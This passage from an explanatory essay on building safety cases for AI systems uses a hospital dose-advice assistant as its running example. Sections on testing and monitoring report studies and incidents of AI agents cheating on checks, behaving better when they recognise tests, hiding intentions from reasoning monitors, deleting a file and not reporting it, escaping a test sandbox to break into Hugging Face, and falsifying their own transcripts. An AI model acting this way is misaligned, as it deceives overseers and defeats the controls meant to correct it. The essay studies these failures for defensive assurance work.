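(probability that A and G both hold) / (probability that A holds) ≥ AC

A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, G for what the model must guarantee, and AC for the lowest acceptable probability of success. Each input counts in proportion to how likely it is to occur in use. The condition covers only inputs that satisfy the assumptions, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the assumptions hold in use.

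Several other things must be true for the estimate to be right:

- The profile must be accurate. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise the inputs to a complex system such as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.
- The test inputs of each kind must resemble the real ones. Simple questions about children's doses would give too low a failure rate for that row of the table.
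- The tester must know the right answers. Dong and colleagues get more out of each labelled input by assuming that inputs very close to it have the same correct classification. They can then estimate what proportion of small variations the model gets wrong. This is more reasonable for pictures than for questions about medicines, where changing one digit of a child's weight can change the right dose.

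Burton doesn't expect failure rates from testing to be enough by themselves in most cases. He also wants evidence about the model's particular weaknesses, and about how well checks during operation stop its errors from causing harm.

### When the conditions of use change

If the hospital moved the assistant from the adult ward to the children's ward, the overall error rate would rise almost fivefold, even though the model was the same. A team could count the new mix of questions and recalculate the rate without testing the model again.

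Failure rates can also change when conditions change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents, built on six leading models, could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if they had seen one that was accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

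A developer who tested these agents one at a time could have honestly claimed a low rate of cheating, but the claim would have been badly wrong for teams. Testing a team of 256 agents provides far less evidence than 256 independent tests, because one agent's cheating makes the next agent more likely to cheat. The developer also could not rely on a reviewer that rejects bad work, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

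If the agent was tested working alone, the stated operating conditions should therefore include "the agent works alone", with a control that keeps it true.

### Equal scores can hide different models

Two models can earn the same score on a test and still behave differently when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained models several times with the same data and procedure, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. In one example, models that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had nearly equal scores on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

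The researchers call such a training procedure *underspecified*, because the data and the test score don't determine which of many possible models it will produce. A safety case author therefore can't use a test of one model to support a claim about every model the procedure produces.

Miller and colleagues later reported more encouraging results in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They compared many image models and found that those with higher scores on ordinary tests usually did better on altered data too, often in a nearly linear relationship. But the relationship was weak on some datasets, and nobody can tell whether it will be strong in new conditions without data from them. Test scores are therefore a sensible way to choose between models, but poor evidence for a particular failure rate in untested conditions.

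The practical remedy is to write a scenario for each change the team can foresee, such as a new camera or a new ward, and run it on the exact model that will go into use.

### Some models recognise tests

A valve or a lookup program behaves the same whether or not an engineer is testing it, unless someone designed it not to. Volkswagen did this with software that recognised emissions tests on its diesel cars. But people had written those instructions, and investigators could find them in the code.

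A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of models being tested and 333 of models in real use, then showed them to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally.

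They scored the answers using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

The benchmark measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked to. Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes their behaviour.

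Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse.

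In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task on which models tend to cheat, telling them that it was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour":

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a test had a large effect, but this and the OpenAI result could both be right, despite the apparent conflict. The added line also mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, which hints at the objective.

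Developers see signs of the same thing in their own audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit records, an investigator using tools that read the model's internal activity found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

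Evaluation awareness can make the rule of three badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases. It recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, so it fails only 0.5% of tests. It would have about a 22% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If it did, the tester would claim a failure rate of at most 1%, when the true rate in use was five times as high. More tests of the same kind would eventually catch a failure, but they would still measure the failure rate in tests rather than the rate in use.

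Adding a safety margin to the test result would not solve this, because nobody knows in advance the size or even the direction of the difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in use. The safety case needs a side-claim that this difference stays within a stated limit. That side-claim can be verifiable, since OpenAI has started to track the difference directly and a team could set the limit in advance, as in the equivalence test for blurred pictures.

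Measuring the difference requires records of real use, which don't exist before the first release, so until then a developer has to rely on substitutes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and audits that search for bad behaviour. A developer could also run a small trial in which a person checks every output.

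### What an update invalidates

Rates of misbehaviour vary widely between models, even those from the same company. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is its average rate of cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The table combines figures from both sources.

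| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company that replaced Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash would have an agent that cheated almost eight times as often in these scenarios. The figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the two Google models is far too large to be due to sampling error.

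The two Claude models are a better example of an update, because Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as an upgrade to Opus 5. Cheating fell from 14.1% to 4.1%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 also did better in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A safety case author who saw only the improvement in cheating might wrongly assume that the rest of the case still held.

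Some model updates change very little. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the runs were independent, differences this small could easily be chance. But the institute had to test every model to learn that the rates were similar.

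An update does not undo the whole safety case. For the medicine assistant, the author might sort the sub-claims like this:

| Sub-claim | What to do after the model changes |
|---|---|
| The formulary contains the correct maximum doses | Nothing |
| The ordering system rejects every order from the model | Confirm that the model has gained no new access, and repeat a short test |
| The model gives a wrong maximum dose in at most 1% of answers | Test again from the beginning |
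| A checking program catches 99% of dangerous doses | Test again, because the new model may make different mistakes |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Measure the difference again |
| The hazard log is complete | Review it, because nurses may ask a more capable model for new kinds of help |

The checking program is easy to overlook because its code has not changed, but the 99% depended on the old model's errors as well as on the program. If the old model's dangerous doses were mostly ten times too high and the new model's are mostly 30% too high, a program that looks for extreme values will miss far more of them.

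The new tests should include questions the developer has not seen, since a model trained on the old questions could pass by repeating memorised answers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. The hospital should also insist on a fixed version of the model, or at least on notice before the supplier changes it.

Frequent updates can make retesting a heavy burden. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks after its predecessor, and it was the third Flash model in six weeks (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity*). A pharmacist who needed 1,000 hours to check 30,000 replies would spend about 25 working weeks on each version. The hospital could skip most updates or make a weaker claim that needs fewer tests.

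A developer might also be tempted to carry an old conclusion forward. Anthropic did something like this for Opus 5.5, where its overall assessment of the risk from misalignment "remains" low, as set out in a report from the month before. The company also ran new tests, so it did not rely on the earlier report alone. In a safety case, carrying a conclusion forward requires a side-claim that the new model is no worse in the respects on which the old conclusion depended.

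### Connecting claims to live measurements

Some researchers propose continuously updated safety cases, often called *dynamic* safety or assurance cases. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapt a practice from self-driving cars, in which developers attach *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, to the claims in a safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, software marks the claim and those that depend on it as doubtful, and someone has to review them. Dong and colleagues similarly suggest continuing to estimate the key quantities in their reliability model while the system is in use.

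For the medicine assistant, the claim might be that at most 1 reply in 1,000 is dangerous. Each week, pharmacists check 200 replies chosen at random, and the claim goes to review if they find two or more dangerous ones. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, chance alone would trigger a review in slightly under 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 100, the chance of triggering a review would be about 60% in the first week and 84% within two weeks.

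A second indicator could track the mix of questions. If the share about children's doses rose from 9% to 30%, the operational profile would be out of date, and the team could recalculate the error rate before anyone was harmed.

These measurements come from real use, so they avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests, but they arrive only after release. If nurses asked 10,000 questions a week, the faulty update would produce about 100 dangerous replies in the first week, while the pharmacists were still collecting their sample. Live measurement therefore suits failures likely to be caught by another safeguard, such as a pharmacist's check before the patient receives the medicine. For a failure that could kill many people the first time it happened, the evidence has to exist before release.

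Like a scenario, an indicator covers only hazards that someone has already thought of.

### Conventional software is not fully specified either

A defender of statistical claims could reply that these difficulties are not special to AI. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 had a written specification that failed to deal with a faulty sensor. Engineers have also long accepted statistical evidence. Dong and colleagues point out that testing against an operational profile is established practice for conventional systems and that industry standards support it. Burton regards drawing conclusions from limited evidence as inherent in most safety assurance. If a regulator accepts a failure rate for a pump, it seems inconsistent to refuse one for a model merely because the model learned its behaviour.

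This is a good reply, and it rescues many useful claims about a fixed version of the model in conditions like those of the tests, as long as the right answer is known and the tolerable failure rate is high enough to test. The maximum-dose claim could qualify if it read, "In the adult wards, the current version of the model gives a wrong maximum dose in at most 1% of answers, and this claim lapses if the version changes or the mix of questions moves outside the stated limits." A test can show this to be false, and a reader can see when it stops applying.

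The reply does not work for claims about very rare failures. To support a limit of 1 failure in a million, the team would need about three million tests without a failure for every version. Conventional software is no easier to test to that level, but engineers can use inspection and proof instead, which they can rarely do for a large learned component. The author would do better to base the claim on something else, such as the ordering system that rejects every order from the model. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing argument will be possible until developers narrow the situations in which the system operates or accept that it will sometimes be unavailable.

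Claims about how an agent behaves outside tests are harder to support. A pump can't recognise a test, so its failure rate on the test bench is good evidence about its failure rate in the hospital. For a model that may recognise tests, the failure rate in tests supports a claim about use only if the team has measured how much it differs from the failure rate in use for that version.

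## Are the effects of tactics on learned components predictable enough to support a claim?

Architects can usually predict the effect of a tactic that acts around a learned component, such as a rule that stops it from placing orders, but they can rarely predict the full effect of one that changes the component itself, such as further training. A claim about the effect of such a change has to rest on tests of the finished component.

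### Why a tactic can support a claim in conventional design

*Deriving Architectural Tactics* (Bachmann, Bass and Klein, 2003) describes how the Software Engineering Institute connects tactics to requirements. The architect uses a *quality attribute model*, a set of equations or rules that links features of the design to the response measure. If the calculated response misses the requirement, the architect uses a tactic to change one of those features and calculates again.

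Suppose a system must recover from a crashed process within one second. The process sends a signal every 200 milliseconds, and a monitor restarts the process if 500 milliseconds pass without one. A signal takes up to 20 milliseconds to arrive, and a restart takes up to 400. In the worst case, the process crashes just after sending a signal, so the recovery time is

20 + 500 + 400 = 920 milliseconds

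A shorter timeout would speed up recovery, but a few lost signals could then cause a needless restart. The architect can compare the options before anyone builds the system:

| Time between signals | Timeout | Lost signals in a row before a false alarm | Longest recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 1 | 720 ms |
| 200 ms | 500 ms | 2 | 920 ms |
| 200 ms | 700 ms | 3 | 1,120 ms |
| 100 ms | 350 ms | 3 | 770 ms |

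A safety case could cite this calculation to support the recovery claim. The calculation depends on the limits for delivery and restart, and on the assumption that a crashed process stops sending signals. Engineers can check each of these separately.

Bachmann and colleagues do a similar calculation for the garage door's limit of 100 milliseconds. They estimate that detecting an obstacle and halting the door takes 5 milliseconds and the operating system takes 1, which leaves 94. A faster detection algorithm might save 1 millisecond, so it isn't worth the effort. The main danger is that other tasks could occupy the processor for more than 94 milliseconds. Bachmann and colleagues therefore choose tactics that give the detection and halting tasks priority over all others.

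The calculation can also rule out a design. Under Bachmann and colleagues' rules, a requirement is untenable if a task's running time can exceed a strict deadline and the architect can change neither the running time nor the deadline.

Not every conventional attribute has such a precise model. For modifiability, preparing a design for a certain kind of change is worthwhile if

I ≤ n(U − P)

where I is the effort of preparing, n is the number of times the change will occur, and U and P are the efforts of making it in an unprepared and a prepared design. If preparation takes 10 days and reduces each change from 5 days to 1, it pays off from the third change. But all four numbers are estimates, and Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that these models are less precise than those for performance.

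### The textbook's safety tactics

The fourth edition of Bass, Clements and Kazman's textbook, *Software Architecture in Practice* (2021), has a chapter on safety. The chapter groups its tactics, which are separate from those Wu and Kelly compiled, by what they do about unsafe states. The examples here apply them to the hospital's medicine assistant.

| Aim | Tactics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unsafe states | Substitution, predictive model | A physical lock on the medicine cabinet replaces a software rule |
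| Detect them | Timeout, timestamp, condition monitoring, sanity checking, comparison | A program checks each dose against the formulary |
| Contain them | Redundancy, limiting the consequences, barriers | The ordering system rejects every order from the model |
| Recover from them | Rollback, repairing the state, reconfiguration | The hospital returns to the previous version of the model |

An architect can apply all of these tactics without knowing how the model works, but some depend on knowing what a wrong output looks like. A timeout detects a missing reply but not a wrong one, and a sanity check that detects an impossible dose will miss a plausible dose of the wrong medicine.

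### What researchers know about tactics for machine learning

*Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems* (Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab, 2025) reviews 206 papers and identifies 11 common quality attributes, 16 tactics and 85 potential trade-offs. *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges* (2021) compiles 20 tactics from 42 articles, ten interviews and a survey of 48 architects.

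The 2025 review matches the tactics to attributes as follows:

| Attribute | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Resource efficiency | Spreading training over several computers, training on users' own devices (*federated learning*), reducing the data |
| Accuracy | Automatic tuning of training settings, automatic choice of algorithm |
| Usability | Human in the loop |
| Reliability | Keeping versions of the data, human in the loop |
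| Security | Intrusion detection, encryption, federated learning |
| Maintainability and portability | Dividing the system into components, packaging software with everything it needs to run |
| Explainability | Simple approximations of individual predictions, models made of explicit rules |
| Fairness | Automatic bias mitigation |
| Data quality | Automatic cleaning and profiling of data |

The remaining attribute, functional suitability, has no tactic because each system has its own functions.

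Safety and fairness were the attributes that the papers mentioned most often, but Indykov and colleagues treat safety as part of reliability. Neither of their reliability tactics limits what a model can do, and none of their 16 tactics is a fallback controller. An architect who relied on this list would miss several of the textbook's most useful safety tactics.

The trade-offs mostly warn architects where problems might arise. For example, monitoring a system's data in real time can improve reliability, security and fairness, but it uses a lot of computing power when there is a lot of data. *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems*, a separate study of four companies by Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber, found conflicts between efficiency and reliability and between accuracy and explainability, each in three of the companies.

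In the review, the researchers recorded only the direction of each effect, deliberately leaving its size out of scope. They included an effect if even one paper reported it, and marked it as ambivalent if papers disagreed about its direction. Four engineers from Swedish AI companies assessed the list of tactics, but only the researchers checked the trade-offs.

Knowing that a tactic tends to improve accuracy helps an architect decide what to test. It cannot support a claim with a threshold, because the safety case's author still can't predict whether the tactic will bring the rate of wrong doses below 1%.

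### Tactics inside the model

A developer can change a learned component by training it on more data, by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on a narrower set of examples), or by *safety training*, which rewards it for refusing dangerous requests and avoiding other unwanted behaviour.

Past training runs are the main evidence for predicting what such a change will do. Suppose a model got children's doses wrong in 4% of answers after training on 1,000 examples, 2% after 2,000 and 1% after 4,000. The developer could reasonably guess 0.5% for 8,000. But the trend describes an average over questions like those in the test, and no equation explains why it should continue. It also doesn't show how the extra training will affect the model's answers about adults.

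Training for one property can change another substantially. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer replies. On tasks where mistakes could be harmful, including medical questions, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer models' scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

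Narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. A developer who looked only at the code in the two datasets would have had no reason to expect the models to behave so differently.

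Training can also weaken a tactic outside the model, such as a monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a second model to check an agent's written reasoning for plans to cheat, then trained the agent with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intentions in its reasoning. The developers would have seen fewer alarms and might have concluded that the agent had improved.

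A developer could still base a claim on tests of a fixed version of the model. The difficulty is in the design loop, where an architect compares options before building them. The architect can calculate each cell of the comparison table for crash detection, but would have to guess the effects of safety training until the developer had trained and tested that version of the model.

The architect also knows which other properties a conventional tactic could affect. Sending signals more often puts more load on the network and processor but does not alter the formulary. After training, however, the safety case author has to assume that any claim about the model's behaviour may no longer hold.

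### Could developers predict the effects by understanding the model?

A good explanation of how a model produces its answers might let developers predict what training will change. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have made progress but have no such explanation for any leading language model.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

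Some newer tools are already useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the descriptions are faithful. Anthropic's monitoring uses tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

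Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models, and that earlier evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled had more ordinary causes. If he is right, prediction may become easier, but knowing what most neurons respond to is far from enough to calculate how a week of fine-tuning will change the rate of wrong doses.

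### Tactics around the model

The evidence for tactics around the model depends on what carries them out. Ordinary code can be inspected or proved correct, but a person's performance has to be tested.

| Tactic | What predicts its effect | What could make the prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An input check that rejects questions about medicines outside the formulary | The code and the list | A nurse uses a brand name that is missing from the list |
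| A limit on actions, such as no access to the ordering system | The access rules and a short test | A nurse copies a wrong dose into an order |
| A simple fallback controller | An analysis of the controller and the time it needs | Nothing detects that the fallback is needed |
| Human review | Trials that measure how many errors reviewers catch | Reviewers become tired or trust the model too much |

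An input check that is itself a trained model has the same problems as any other learned component, so it would need test results too.

Claims about the ordinary code are becoming much easier to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Proofs like these have historically taken experts years.

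The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

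The proof covers every input up to a set size, while a fuzz test covers only the inputs someone tried, so the author does not need the rule of three for that claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 particular test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A safety case would need to state these conditions as context and explain why the real machine matches the model.

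A proof that code doesn't crash also doesn't show that it enforces the right rule. A useful proof for the hospital would show that the ordering system rejects every request carrying the model's credentials and leaves the list of orders unchanged. Claude has proved something closer to this for zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, by showing that the code follows its published specification. The hospital would first have to write its own specification, including every way an order can enter the system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the bottleneck.

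These proofs make it more attractive to base as much of the safety argument as possible on ordinary code. They do not cover the learned component, which still has no complete specification.

### A fallback has to start in time

Lui Sha described the classic fallback arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, thoroughly checked one stands by. Separate logic transfers control to the simple controller while it can still bring the system back to safety. The safety claim can then depend mostly on the simple controller and the switching logic.

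Suppose a learned component controls an insulin pump, and the fallback is to stop the pump. Blood sugar must not go below 70 milligrams per decilitre. With invented figures, it can fall by 2 a minute, the sensor's readings are 10 minutes old, and insulin already in the body can lower it by another 25 after the pump stops. The switch must therefore happen when the reading reaches

70 + (2 × 10) + 25 = 115

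If the monitor waited until the reading was 80, the true level would already be 60 and could fall to 35, so the fallback would be too late even if it worked as designed. The safety case needs a claim that the switching point allows for the fastest possible fall, and evidence that the sensor is never more than 10 minutes behind.

This calculation is possible because the pump has a sensor that measures the relevant quantity. The medicine assistant has no equivalent sensor to detect bad advice, so the hospital may not know that it needs a fallback.

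A detector must also be running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which concludes that the company's current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time.

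Even a running monitor can receive bad information. The evaluator METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. Henry points out that a monitor that reads what agents write depends on text these agents were trying to edit. Newer models may also give monitors less to read, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

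### Human reviewers make mistakes too

People often review a model's output less reliably when the output sounds confident. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
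|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

These figures come from one task and do not transfer directly to pharmacists checking doses. But they show that a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases can be a very poor guide to how often they will correct the model.

The difference matters to the safety case. If 100 of every 10,000 replies are dangerous and pharmacists catch 95 of them, 5 get through. If they catch only 45, then 55 get through, eleven times as many.

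The hospital could measure the rate by secretly planting errors in the replies waiting for review. A safeguard would stop any planted errors that the pharmacists approve from reaching nurses. If the pharmacists caught 90 of 100, the safety case could claim that they catch at least about 82% of errors, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The hospital should repeat the trial when the model or the pharmacists' workload changes. As with the infusion pump and its alarm, the pharmacists and the program that checks doses may fail together, by missing the same errors.

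## Do claims about separate attributes add up to a claim of safety?

Claims that a system is accurate, fast, available and secure amount to a safety claim only if nothing harmful could happen while all of them were true. A list of attributes rarely meets this condition by itself, because harm often comes from how a system's parts interact.

### What a valid division requires

The sub-claims and the side-claim must together guarantee that the claim above them is true in the stated context. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reject steps in which the sub-claims merely suggest the conclusion, because the gap could hide a safety flaw.

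One part of a safety case about cyberattacks comes close to meeting this condition. The claim is that the developer will detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine its three sub-claims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
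- The model goes offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The limits total seven days, so the claim follows if nothing else causes a delay between the stages. That condition is the side-claim.

Now suppose the safety case for the hospital's medicine assistant makes four attribute claims: the assistant calculates the right dose for the weight it receives, replies within five seconds, is available 99.9% of the time, and serves only authorised staff. To reply quickly, it keeps the last patient's weight in memory for ten minutes. An authorised nurse finishes with an adult who weighs 80 kilograms and asks about a child. The assistant uses the adult's weight to calculate the child's dose, which could kill the child even though all four claims are true.

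### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who has criticised safety cases, gives a real example of this kind in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because its engines stopped about 40 metres above the ground. Sensors in the legs produced brief false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal for them. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both did what their requirements specified.

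Leveson argues that safety is an *emergent* property: it depends on how the parts interact with each other, with people and with their surroundings, so checking the parts separately can't establish it. She also distinguishes safety from reliability, since a part can reliably do something dangerous. She proposes starting with the hazards of the whole system and working out what limits on the parts are needed to prevent them.

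Dividing a system into parts can work, but the lander's requirements were incomplete. If the software had been required to ignore signals from the legs until they had finished unfolding, parts that met their requirements would have landed the craft correctly. Testing the legs and the software against their own requirements could not reveal the missing requirement; finding it required someone to consider the whole landing.

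*Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, Rushby's slides on joint work with the statistician Bev Littlewood, describes a related incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the one that appeared healthier controlled the output. Both had faults, and the one given control could not send its output. Backup systems did not start because the computers had not reported that both had failed. Two engines stopped, and the crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam. Unlike in Leveson's example, component faults contributed, but so did the interaction between the rules for choosing a computer and for starting the backup.

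AI developers can make a similar mistake when they automate safety arguments. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes rules for combining machine-readable claims about data, models and tools. One example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. As written, the formula for "truthful" requires accurate documents and a good score for finding the relevant ones, but the example deployment check treats these requirements as sufficient. The chatbot could find an accurate document and still misreport its contents.

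### How doubt accumulates

Even if a division is valid, the author may be unsure whether each sub-claim is true. Suppose there are ten sub-claims, all of them necessary, and the author is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Without any assumption about dependence, the total doubt can be no greater than the sum of the ten doubts, so the confidence is at least

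1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

It could be as high as 95% if the sub-claims were all true or all false together.

| Confidence in each of ten sub-claims | All true, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

At 99%, assuming independence barely changes the result, so the author can use the lower limit instead of justifying the assumption.

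The side-claim is also uncertain. If the author is 95% confident in each sub-claim but only 90% confident that the ten are enough, the figures fall to 54% with independence and 40% without it. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment with just seven components would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. They expect this to be very hard, especially where experts must judge future events.

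Low confidence matters because the system may be much more dangerous if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct, and R₂ is the estimated risk without it. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is dangerous if the safety case is correct and 1 in 100 otherwise, and the author is 95% confident in the case. The overall rate is then about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong.

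### The right calculation depends on the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidences in sub-claims or adding the doubts about them, but they no longer recommend either method for general use. Both methods give very low confidence for large arguments and largely ignore why the sub-claims support the main claim. The table uses their example of three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

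| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with unknown dependence | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Multiply, using confidence in each given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average the confidences | 85% |
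| Each is an independent reason to believe the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Taking the highest result suits a claim such as "the program contains no unreachable code", which engineers might support with both testing and automated code analysis. It does not work for a list of attributes such as accuracy and security, because evidence for each supports a different claim, and a good result for one cannot make up for a bad result for the other.

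When a safety claim is divided by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend averaging the confidence in each sub-claim, weighted by its share of the risk. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from other cases, including both together. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%. This average estimates how much of the concern the argument has removed. The probability that all three sub-claims are true is lower, about 68% if they are independent. An author who needs every hazard to be under control should report that figure too.

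Bloomfield and Rushby calculate these numbers only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound. They use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help, and they give little weight to the absolute values. That seems wise, since the inputs are usually people's judgements.

### Two safeguards can fail on the same input

Authors may also want to multiply failure rates when two safeguards, or *channels*, protect against the same harm. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, multiplying suggests that both will fail together once in a million. Rushby explains that this is usually too optimistic because some situations are difficult for both channels. Littlewood and Miller's model of the problem is

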